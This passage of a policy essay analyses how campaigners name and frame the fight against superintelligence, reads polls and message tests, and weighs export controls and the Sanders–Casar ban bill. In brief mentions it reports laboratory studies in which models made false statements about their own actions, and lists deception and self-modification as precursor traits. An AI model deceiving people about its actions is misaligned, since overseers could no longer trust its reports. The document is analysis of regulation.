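Their best example of renaming concerns the cutting of girls' genitals, a custom in parts of Africa and elsewhere. Outsiders used to discuss it in neutral-sounding terms such as "female circumcision", which suggested a comparison with male circumcision, a practice many people see as a private medical or cultural matter. In the 1970s campaigners began to say "female genital mutilation" instead. The new name removed that comparison, suggested one with castration, which people fear far more, and presented the practice as violence against women. This implied that somebody was committing the violence and that governments ought to stop it. The UN later studied the practice and recommended ways to end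 it.

A frame that persuades a foreign ministry may mean little to the people closest to the harm. In a survey across five African countries, most women who opposed the practice called it a bad tradition and did not use the campaigners' language of health or human rights.

Campaigners against superintelligence start from a worse position than the activists who renamed genital cutting. That practice already had millions of living victims, and legislators could define it by the injury. No superintelligent system exists, so its opponents need a name for something they cannot show or measure.

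### Seven names and the laws they suggest

| Name | What it makes vivid | What it leaves out | Whom it attracts | Legal definition it invites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Killer robots" | A machine deciding to kill | Ordinary-looking weapons with an autonomous mode | NGOs, journalists, the public | A class of weapon |
| "Superintelligence" | A mind that people can't match | Who is building it, and what harm it would do | Worried scientists, but also people who want it built | A level of ability |
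| "Red lines" | A limit nobody may cross | Where the limit is | Diplomats, scientists, some company staff | A list of forbidden uses and behaviours |
| "Pause" | A button that stops work at once | What must happen before work resumes | People who like AI but fear its speed | A threshold, plus a date or condition for restarting |
| "Pacing" | A runner holding a sensible speed | Whether anyone would ever stop | Employees and heads of AI companies | A maximum rate of progress |
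| "Race to replace" | Machines taking people's jobs and relationships | The difference between losing a job and losing control of AI | Unions, churches, artists | Limits on using AI in place of people |
| "Pro-human" | People on one side, machines on the other | Any particular demand | Almost everyone | None |

"Superintelligence" does badly on Keck and Sikkink's test because it names no wrong and no culprit, and it sounds like a compliment. Opponents can also take it over easily, as President Trump did, whereas nobody could do this with "female genital mutilation". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, and added that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Campaigners want people to hear the word the way they hear "plutonium",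 but Trump used it as the name of a prize.

The word also causes trouble for lawmakers. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity, and nobody can safely test for the second property. So the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to deceive people, modify their own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A regulator could test for these. But in laboratory studies, models have already made false statements about their own actions, so a court that read "deceive" broadly might apply the ban to products already on sale. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, which suggests he wants a narrower reading.

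The name "red lines" implies a prohibition but doesn't specify what is prohibited, so people who accept the name still have much to work out. One example from the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would prohibit deploying systems whose powers of persuasion "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" and that are used to manipulate large populations simultaneously. To enforce this, a regulator would need a test of persuasion, a group of human experts to compare with, and a way to tell manipulation from advertising.

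"Pause" and "pacing" are also names for remedies, and the industry finds them easier to accept. Team Human reports that the heads of all four leading AI companies now publicly call for a slowdown. Its own slogans, "Build the brakes" and "Enforce a speed limit", use driving images that are easy to understand, but drivers use brakes and speed limits on the way to somewhere they want to go. These images suit a slowdown and may make an indefinite ban harder to argue for.

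"Race to replace" passes the test best. The Pro-Human AI Declaration uses it for a future in which companies replace people as creators, carers and companions, and then in most jobs. The phrase presents replacement as a choice companies are making, which audiences might otherwise see as natural progress. However, a law against replacing people would apply more clearly to a supermarket's self-service checkout than to an experiment at a frontier developer.

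In March 2026, Hardin announced the Declaration as defining the goals of a "growing pro-human movement". "Pro-human" works much like "pro-life" and "pro-choice" in the American argument over abortion, because it makes opponents seem to oppose something nobody wants to oppose. The label's weakness is that an AI executive can claim it as easily as a union leader can, and Mustafa Suleyman already describes his goal at Microsoft as "humanist superintelligence".

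### Whether "killer robots" was a mistake

"Killer robots" is short and names a wrong, killing, and a wrongdoer, the robots. The political scientists Rosert and Sauer call it a double-edged term in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020). It conveys a powerful threat, and news editors routinely illustrate it with a picture of the Terminator. But the term also makes the subject feel like science fiction, and governments that oppose a treaty can dismiss the talks as premature speculation about weapons that don't exist.

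This criticism is part of a larger one, that campaigners copied a strategy that had worked against landmines without adapting it to a different sort of weapon. Rosert and Sauer compare autonomous weapons with landmines and with blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995. Campaigners could sum up the earlier cases in a few words: mines maim civilians, and blinding people is cruel. Autonomous weapons are harder to describe:

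- They cause no characteristic injury. A person killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as a person killed by a piloted one.
- They have no characteristic appearance. Autonomy is a function that armies can add to almost any weapon, so there is no clear category to ban.
- They don't necessarily break existing law. Campaigners argued that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers, but engineers may fix that.

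Rosert and Sauer consider the lack of a clear category the most important of these problems. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, they also point out that condemning these weapons as indiscriminate, as the legal argument does, implies that a more accurate version would be acceptable. They would prefer campaigners to argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They also recommend that campaigners seek a legal duty to keep weapons under human control, rather than a ban on a category of weapons, and press the members of the UN weapons convention to decide by majority vote.

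The campaign has since moved some way towards this advice. Rosert and Sauer noted that it had begun to embrace a duty of human control in its latest working paper. Stop Killer Robots now wants a treaty that would prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, and an argument from dignity supports that demand much better than an argument from error.

Campaigners kept the name, and there is little sign that it has held them back. In 2020, 30 members of the convention wanted to begin negotiating a binding instrument immediately, and the campaign now counts 130 countries in favour of one. The two figures measure different things, but support is unlikely to have grown so much if the name had embarrassed diplomats. The United States and Russia have military reasons to refuse, which different wording would not remove. The complaint that the weapons are imaginary has also weakened, since both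 sides in Ukraine have used drones that can follow a target without a pilot in the last part of an attack.

Dignity has its own weakness, which is that it is abstract. People can picture a child who has lost a leg to a mine more easily than the difference between two ways of being shot. Experienced campaigners seem unwilling to give up the focus on victims. Harvard Law School's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide to campaigning in difficult times, recommends adapting the humanitarian approach while preserving its basic principles. In it, Hine-Wai Loose of Control Arms, a campaign on the arms trade, describes a moral obligation to people "caught up in the worst of situations". That obligation is a good reason to campaign for civilians in a war, but opponents of superintelligence can't use it as a guide, because superintelligence has no victims yet.

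### Films, protests and comparisons

Campaigners against autonomous weapons had no real victims to show, so the Future of Life Institute tried to fill that gap with fictional ones in *Slaughterbots*, a short film it released in 2017. In the film, an executive presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a person's face and fires a small explosive into their skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. Stuart Russell, who advised the film-makers, says at the end that there is still time to prevent this. Campaigners showed the film to diplomats at the UN in Geneva.

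The film was widely seen, but Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, disputed its realism. He objected that it assumed governments would mass-produce such drones and that no defence would work against them. Russell and colleagues replied that mass production was what a treaty would prevent. The exchange shows that when campaigners use fiction as evidence, critics can dispute the invented details. There is little evidence that the film changed any government's position.

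Opponents of superintelligence have no film as famous, but a few have staged hunger strikes. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began one outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to state publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all other major developers agreed to do the same. The demand was shrewd because the promise would have required little of DeepMind at the time, and campaigners could have held the company to it later. DeepMind did not make the promise during the strike.

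A hunger strike adds visible suffering to an issue that otherwise has none. But the strikers cause the suffering themselves, so onlookers may admire their conviction without blaming the company. PauseAI directed blame more clearly in June 2025, when its members staged a mock trial outside DeepMind's London office and accused the company of breaking a safety promise. Making DeepMind the defendant showed onlookers whom to blame and what the company was expected to do if found guilty.

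The 2023 extinction statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Such comparisons make the risk from AI seem more serious by linking it to dangers on which governments already spend a great deal of money. They also suggest remedies, most of which are not bans. Governments prepare for pandemics, and they guard nuclear material while several of them keep nuclear weapons. Team Human explicitly likens its plan for tracking chips to the tracking of "the ingredients for nukes". It also cites the treaty that protected the ozone layer, which is a closer precedent for prohibition because governments banned ozone-depleting chemicals before most of the predicted harm had occurred. By then, however, scientists had measured a hole in the ozone layer, and industry could develop substitutes.

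Sanders has preferred to compare the dangers of AI to accidents rather than wars, and has warned of an AI catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl. The name evokes a real place and real casualties, and it implies negligence by identifiable people.

On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute created a different sort of image at its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree about very little, spoke from the same stage (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". The announced programme also included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic a week before (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*).

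Both men used the "pro-human" frame to blame the technology industry. Sanders attacked AI executives' donations to political groups, and Bannon said Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs". But their remedies conflicted. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the technology from the Chinese Communist Party and stop all chip sales to China. A treaty would need Chinese cooperation, which Bannon's plan would make less likely.

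The next day, Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The Assembly may have encouraged her, but Coxon's resignation, which politicians were still discussing, may have too.

### What the polls measure

Polls find large majorities for restricting AI, and campaigners often quote them. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) illustrates what such figures can and can't support. It reports an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February 2026.

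Respondents chose between two statements about how AI should be developed. In the institute's summary, Statement A described AI that serves people and doesn't replace them, with humans in charge, limits on concentrated power, protection for children and relationships, strong privacy rights, and companies accountable for harm. Statement B described fast progress without heavy rules, in which safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred Statement A by 80% to 10%.

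The comparison is lopsided because Statement A combines at least six popular aims, while B mentions no benefit, such as new medicines, that might persuade a voter to give them up. Neither statement suited a voter who wanted both fast development and strict protection for children. The result shows that voters prefer safeguards when the safeguards appear to have no downside. It doesn't measure support for a ban, since neither summary mentions one.

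In a separate question about a ban, the institute found that 69% agreed, and 9% disagreed, that governments should prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. This is much better evidence. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements they read, and the reassuring conditions in this one probably raised the figure further, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a 60-point gap.

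The survey is also less precise than its size suggests. The institute weighted the answers by several characteristics and by how well respondents did on attention checks, which included questions about fictional politicians. The resulting margin of error is ±4.7 percentage points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 435 people. The institute also writes that 73% of Trump voters chose Statement A and that "of those only 14%" preferred the fast approach, but nobody could choose both. The 14% presumably refers to all Trump voters.

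Team Human cites a September 2026 poll in which 68% of voters backed "a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence". These are different policies, so if a government offered only a pause, campaigners for a permanent ban couldn't assume they had the support of all 68%.

Pollsters could get a more useful answer by asking a random half of respondents about a ban in the usual words, and the other half about a ban that would delay some medical research or that China might not join. The difference between the halves would show how well support holds up against the arguments opponents use. Trump's main argument, that America must beat China, appears in neither of the institute's statements.

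### Which messages people prefer

People can support a policy without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which messages would make Americans most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that has since endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

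They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 people in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Each message came up about three times per person. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas in an ordinary survey they can rate everything as important.

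Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, which scored consistently well across all three versions. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, strongest among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about existential risk (the danger of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) came last. Existential risk did better with people aged 18 to 24 than with any other age group, but still ranked only fourth of the six topics among them.

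Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme" for engaging the public, but their test supports a weaker claim. It ranks messages against each other, so it has no effect size in the usual sense. It can't show how many people the highest-ranked message would persuade to sign a petition, or that the lowest-ranked one would persuade nobody. Three messages are also a small sample of what campaigners could say on a theme, and one unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the whole score for mental health.

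Other figures they cite complicate the conclusion. Around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In the foundation's own survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. More than a few people seem to worry about extinction, but they choose other worries when they have to pick. People in the foundation's survey also ranked AI as a whole low among society's main problems, below war, climate change and unemployment.

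The researchers suggest that the result was poor because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers outside their own experience. They admit that nobody has directly tested these explanations for AI. Their fieldwork predates the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation. Coxon's warning reached a huge audience, which shows that the subject can attract attention, though views are much easier to get than letters to Congress.

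### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics think warnings about extinction do damage even when they fail to mobilise anyone. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 Nature editorial that told people to stop discussing "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, campaigns against superintelligence hinder campaigns against biased algorithms or fake images.

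*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms.

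Any bias the researchers had was probably against this result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes referred dismissively to "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. The University of Zurich quotes her careful conclusion that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

The experiments measured individuals' worries just after they read a few headlines, but critics often make a political argument, that executives use distant dangers to dominate policy debates and avoid rules on what they sell today. A legislature has limited time, so one subject can displace another even if voters care about both. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds this political argument weak. Even if companies do steer discussion towards the future, critics still have to show that warnings about extinction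 are the cause. People who warn about extinction also often want regulation now, which strengthens the case for controlling current systems. The campaigns' demands support this reply, since the Pro-Human AI Declaration asks for child protection and liability as well as a conditional ban.

### A harm without past victims

Campaigners against superintelligence have to choose between victims who exist and the harm they most want to prevent.

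Children are the most persuasive of the existing victims. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, but rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. The researchers caution that search data are volatile, but the contrast is striking. Children's deaths also bring the campaign parents who can speak from experience. Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and few others in the debate over superintelligence can speak about loss with her authority.

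Workers are more numerous, and messages about jobs scored highest. But in focus groups, people rarely thought of the threat to their own jobs as connected with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. In Keck and Sikkink's terms, they saw the harm as natural. Unions can change that by naming the employers and developers responsible, so the support of the teachers' and actors' unions is valuable to the Declaration.

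Families are a promising audience too. In the foundation's survey, 52% of parents worried about their child becoming friends with an AI, and 69% worried about their child having a romantic relationship with one.

None of these harms is an argument for banning superintelligence. A government could respond to a teenager's death with age limits on chatbots, and to lost jobs with unemployment benefits. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to broader measures, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. They warn that it might produce only parental controls. Even the broader measures are regulation, and they don't claim that these would lead to a prohibition. A campaign that recruits bereaved parents and then asks legislators for something else could also appear to be using the parents.

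An appeal to extinction fits the demand for a ban exactly, because a ban is a reasonable response to something that might kill everyone. However, it requires more imagination from the audience. Nuclear disarmers had a similar problem in 1983, when *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, reached a huge American audience. But those viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War.

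The ban on blinding lasers suggests that a campaign doesn't always need past victims, since states agreed to it before armies had blinded large numbers of soldiers with lasers. The campaign probably does have to warn of a familiar injury, though. Early attempts to restrict lasers as "future weapons" seemed less urgent than action on napalm, and campaigners did better once they talked about blindness, which everyone could imagine.

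The nearest equivalent for superintelligence may be losing control to people who never asked permission. In the foundation's survey, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did, and respondents described technological change as something that happens to them. Campaigners can tie this fear to a real event, the Hugging Face break-in. A story about companies that can't control what they build already has a victim and a culprit, and it connects directly to superintelligence. Campaigners would still have to explain why legislators should forbid the next system rather than just require better safeguards on this one.

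## Trade, export controls and diplomatic pressure on states

A country that bans superintelligence can stop only the developers its own law reaches. Others can continue, perhaps with their governments' encouragement. To stop them too, campaigners need material leverage, which comes from states that can withhold something those governments want.

### How one state puts pressure on another

Campaigners first have to persuade a state with a large market or a scarce product to act. That state then tells the target state what it must do and what it will lose if it refuses. The target's leaders weigh that loss against what they expect to gain by carrying on, and allow for the chance that the threat is a bluff.

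The persuading is often the hardest part, because exporters who would lose customers lobby against sanctions.

A threat of sanctions also has to include a credible promise to end them if the state meets clear conditions. Leaders who expect to lose their imports whatever they do have no reason to comply.

### Sanctions on South Africa and trade rules for the ozone layer

Opponents of apartheid, South Africa's system of racial segregation and white minority rule, spent years asking foreign governments for sanctions. In 1986 the US Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto, with the Republican-controlled Senate voting 78 to 21 to override. The Act banned new American investment in South Africa and imports of its coal, uranium, steel, textiles and farm produce.

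It also set conditions for ending the sanctions. South Africa's government had to free Nelson Mandela and other political prisoners, lift the state of emergency, legalise opposition parties, repeal two of the main segregation laws and agree to negotiate with representatives of the black majority. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush decided that the government had met them, and he lifted the sanctions.

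Researchers disagree about how much the sanctions contributed to ending apartheid. The economist Philip Levy argued in 1999 that they did limited economic damage, and gave more weight to black South Africans' own resistance, the rising cost of apartheid and the fall of the Soviet Union. Foreign banks had also refused to renew short-term loans in 1985, before the Act passed. The case shows that campaigners can get a strong state to act against its president's wishes, but it is weaker evidence that trade sanctions change the target's policy.

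The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to encourage countries to join. Members had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. They also agreed to restrict imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it complied with the treaty's limits.

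These rules became stronger as more countries joined. A country that stayed out to sell cheap chemicals lost customers with every new member and would eventually have had almost nobody to trade with. From 1990, richer members also paid into a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had joined. The fund and the substitutes also helped bring countries in, but the trade rules removed the main commercial reason for staying outside.

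### When the loss outweighs the gain

An example with invented figures shows how much of a product a coalition would need to control. Suppose a government wants to build a banned AI system. It values success at $200 billion and puts its chance of success at 40%, so its expected gain is $80 billion. The rest of its economy uses imported AI chips, and losing all of them would cost $120 billion. A coalition of states controls part of the world's chip supply and threatens to cut it off. Other suppliers keep selling the country as many chips as before.

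If the project already has all the chips it needs, the threat works only as a punishment. The government then compares $80 billion with the coalition's share of $120 billion, so it gives up only if the coalition controls more than two-thirds of supply.

But if the project also depends on imported chips, cutting them off makes it less likely to succeed. If its chance of success falls in proportion to the chips it loses, the coalition needs to control only 40% of supply.

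| Coalition's share of chip supply | Loss to the economy | Expected gain if the project has its chips | Expected gain if it needs imported chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | $36 billion | $80 billion: builds | $56 billion: builds |
| 50% | $60 billion | $80 billion: builds | $40 billion: stops |
| 70% | $84 billion | $80 billion: stops | $24 billion: stops |
| 90% | $108 billion | $80 billion: stops | $8 billion: stops |

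Chips are a better lever than, say, access to a car market, because withholding them both punishes a government and obstructs its development of dangerous AI.

The result depends heavily on what the government believes. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the coalition will carry out its threat, 70% of supply is no longer enough in either case. If its leaders think that superintelligence would decide the contest between the great powers, they might value success at $2 trillion. The expected gain would then be $800 billion, far more than the $120 billion punishment. The coalition could still succeed by obstructing the project, but it would need about 87% of supply.

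Information can further lower the share of supply that exporters must control. If leaders value success at $200 billion and scientists persuade them that the project also carries a 5% chance of a $1 trillion disaster at home, its expected gain falls from $80 billion to $30 billion. Control of just over a quarter of supply would then be enough, even if the threat served only as punishment. Expert reports and testimony can therefore achieve much of what a trade threat would, at no cost to exporters.

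### Who controls the levers

| Lever | Who controls it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced AI chips | The United States, where Nvidia designs them, and Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of them | Chips already sold keep working |
| Chipmaking machines | The Netherlands, where ASML is the only maker of the most advanced printing machines, with Japan and the United States | Existing factories keep running, so the effect takes years |
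| Cloud access | Mainly the United States, home of Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Customers can rent through a company in another country |
| Market access | The European Union, the United States, China and other large importers | It blocks sales but not secret development |
| Aid | Rich donor governments and development banks | The countries most likely to build superintelligence don't need it |
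| Investment screening | The governments of the investor and of the company receiving the money | A state can pay for its own project |

The first two levers are the most promising because few countries control them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists several more bottlenecks in the supply chain, including silicon wafers, chip design software and advanced optics. A handful of governments acting together could probably exceed all the thresholds in the example, at least for a few years.

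Some of those governments already use export controls, but for a different purpose. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and the Netherlands and Japan later restricted exports of chipmaking machines. American officials wanted to hold back China's military and its technology. The controls did not depend on safety, so a Chinese developer could not have regained access to the chips by accepting safety inspections.

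In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a bill in Congress, would tighten licensing again. Its full name refers to exports of "weaponizable" technology to "covered high-risk actors". Steve Bannon has demanded that America stop all chip sales to China. All of these measures might slow a dangerous AI project in China, but none gives Beijing a reason to ban one.

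Under an export control conditional on safety, an importing country would know which AI rules it had to adopt. Bernie Sanders proposed such a control in March 2026 in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Act would stop construction of large AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed laws to protect the public. It would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres or large-scale AI training to any country without comparable laws.

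These conditions go far beyond safety. Besides requiring government review of AI products before release, the laws would have to share AI's economic gains with workers, let communities reject data centres, and ensure that new centres created union jobs and did not raise electricity bills. Hardly any country has such laws, and the export ban would begin as soon as the Act took effect, so close allies would lose their supply along with China. A coalition needs those allies, so a narrower condition, such as independent testing and a ban on superintelligence, would be much more useful.

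### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders followed up with a broader bill, which he and Greg Casar introduced on September 23. It would permanently ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

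The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had announced a lower threshold for superintelligence three weeks earlier. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, an AI as capable as an ordinary professional might have counted.

The bill's ban on systems with "precursor" traits reaches much further. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six traits, including inside a company. One trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The strongest criticism of the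 drafting is that, by this description, the bill would outlaw products now in use.

The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI systems. Stan reports that a summary of the bill defines these as systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more computing operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models above the same threshold pose systemic risk, and outside estimates suggest GPT-4 had passed it by 2023. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so slow government hiring could prolong it.

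After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would submit plans before starting development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call. The department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of outside experts would advise it.

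The sponsors compare the maximum prison sentence of 20 years with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, which could worry an engineer who misjudged a model's capabilities.

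The part about other countries is much less detailed. The new department would work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. According to the sponsors' press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, American policy would be to use "allied coordination, and policies such as export controls" to prevent anyone from developing it anywhere. This policy would give officials a purpose for export controls that current law lacks. But unlike Sanders's March bill, the sponsors' description doesn't specify which exports would stop or what a country would have to do to restore them, so a president who disliked the policy could choose to do very little to carry it out.

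Some people who share the sponsors' worries don't support the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary. He opposed the September announcement because he saw it as a permanent ban by one country acting alone (Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an American advocacy group, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

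Gioino (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, that the bill had not moved since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee in September. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and Sanders plans to introduce it again. It will have a better chance then, because Democrats won both chambers in November and will decide which bills get a vote. Sanders is set to chair the committee on health, education, labour and pensions, so he could hold hearings, although the bill went to a different committee.

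The bill is still unlikely to become law soon. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto this one. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Congress overrode Reagan in 1986, but by then many Republicans had broken with him over South Africa. Casar thinks a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone might attract some Republicans. It would drop much of the ban but keep the part that most directly concerns how a developer might reach superintelligence.

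In the speech that Gioino reported, Sanders called AI a national emergency, but only a president can formally declare one. A 1977 law lets a president who declares an emergency over a largely foreign threat block many kinds of trade and finance with other countries. Reagan used that law in 1985 to impose sanctions on South Africa, partly to forestall stronger ones from Congress. A future president could use it against a foreign superintelligence project without waiting for Congress to pass a new one.

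### Draft treaties and what campaigners ask for

Several groups have drafted international treaties on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published one in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under its first article, members promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and each "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" by other members to dissuade and prevent non-members from doing so.

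The wording is broad enough to cover an export ban, but a member could satisfy it just by not interfering. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) confirms that the article does not require members to enforce the prohibition on outsiders. The Montreal Protocol was stricter, because every member had to restrict its own trade.

MIRI modelled the article on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but its drafters recognise that their task is harder. India, Pakistan and Israel got nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The NPT still has value despite these four failures, but the MIRI drafters think a single country's success in building superintelligence could be fatal for everyone, so their agreement can't allow even one. On that view, an optional duty to help seems too weak, though it might make a nervous government more willing to sign.

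*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a much more definite trade measure, a Secure Chips Agreement. Members would restrict non-members' access to the most advanced AI chips, and membership would be tied to an international agency that monitored AI safety. This is close to the Montreal method, in which countries join because they lose supply if they stay out. The agreement would build on the export controls that America and its allies already run, which makes it more practical but also gives China reason to suspect an American plan to stay ahead.

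An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It draws on the Chemical Weapons Convention as well as the NPT. The convention contains a trade measure of this type, which bars members from selling the most dangerous listed chemicals to countries outside it.

These drafts are addressed to any state that might join. Campaigners who wanted to copy the opponents of apartheid would make one request of one government. They could ask the Dutch government, for example, to license exports of ASML's machines only to countries that ban superintelligence and admit inspectors. Sanders's March bill is a similar request to the United States, but it came from a senator rather than from campaigners. Campaigners helped supply his reasons, since the bill's findings quote both the 2023 pause letter and the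 Statement on Superintelligence. Neither the Statement's one sentence nor its preamble mentions exports.

Sanders has appealed to Trump to negotiate with Xi Jinping, and Representative Ro Khanna asked both leaders for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards" when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. Steinhauser had called earlier that month for a deal that both sides could verify and enforce. Washington could use chips as leverage in such talks by offering Beijing more of them in return for inspections, but it would have to want the inspections more than the revenue from chip sales or its lead in AI.

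### Whether trade pressure would work

Trade law is probably the smallest obstacle. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid export bans, but they allow exceptions to protect human life and health and essential security interests. A dispute about shrimp shows how a conditional import ban can survive. In 1995 Earth Island Institute, an American campaign group, won a court order that made the US government refuse shrimp from countries that didn't protect sea turtles. WTO judges ruled in 1998 that officials had applied the rule unfairly, but they accepted a revised version in 2001, after the United States agreed to recognise any equally effective protection.

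An AI measure would therefore be safer from legal challenge if it accepted different national laws with the same effect. Sanders's March bill helps by asking only for "comparable" laws, but union wages in foreign data centres would be hard to justify as a protection of human life. In practice, a powerful state faces little risk from a WTO complaint. China filed one against American chip controls in December 2022, but the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019, so a losing government can leave a case unresolved by appealing.

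Smuggling is more serious. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. In the worked example, if the target replaced half of the chips it lost, the coalition would need to control 80% of supply instead of 40% to stop it, and if the project already had its chips, even complete control wouldn't be enough.

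The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling chips, factories and cloud access could still detect and deter a project outside the agreement. The argument is fairly convincing for very large projects, which need tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity in a few places. It gets weaker as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, because fewer smuggled chips would then be enough.

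Controls also push their targets to make the product themselves. After the UN imposed an arms embargo in 1977, South Africa, which already made petrol from coal, built an arms industry large enough to export. China has had the same incentive since 2022 and has spent heavily on its own chips. Advanced chipmaking takes many years to copy, and a delay of even a few years could be very valuable if governments used it to negotiate. But if they use controls only for national advantage, the delay will pass without an agreement, and China might no longer need foreign chips by the time a government offers them in exchange for safety commitments.

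The hardest problem is that the state with the most leverage, the United States, is also a target. It was not practising apartheid when it sanctioned South Africa, but it is home to most of the leading AI developers. The Netherlands and Taiwan also control bottlenecks in chip production and could in theory press Washington, but neither is likely to risk its ties with the United States. The most advanced machines made by the Dutch company ASML depend on a light source from its subsidiary in California, and Taiwan relies on American military support.

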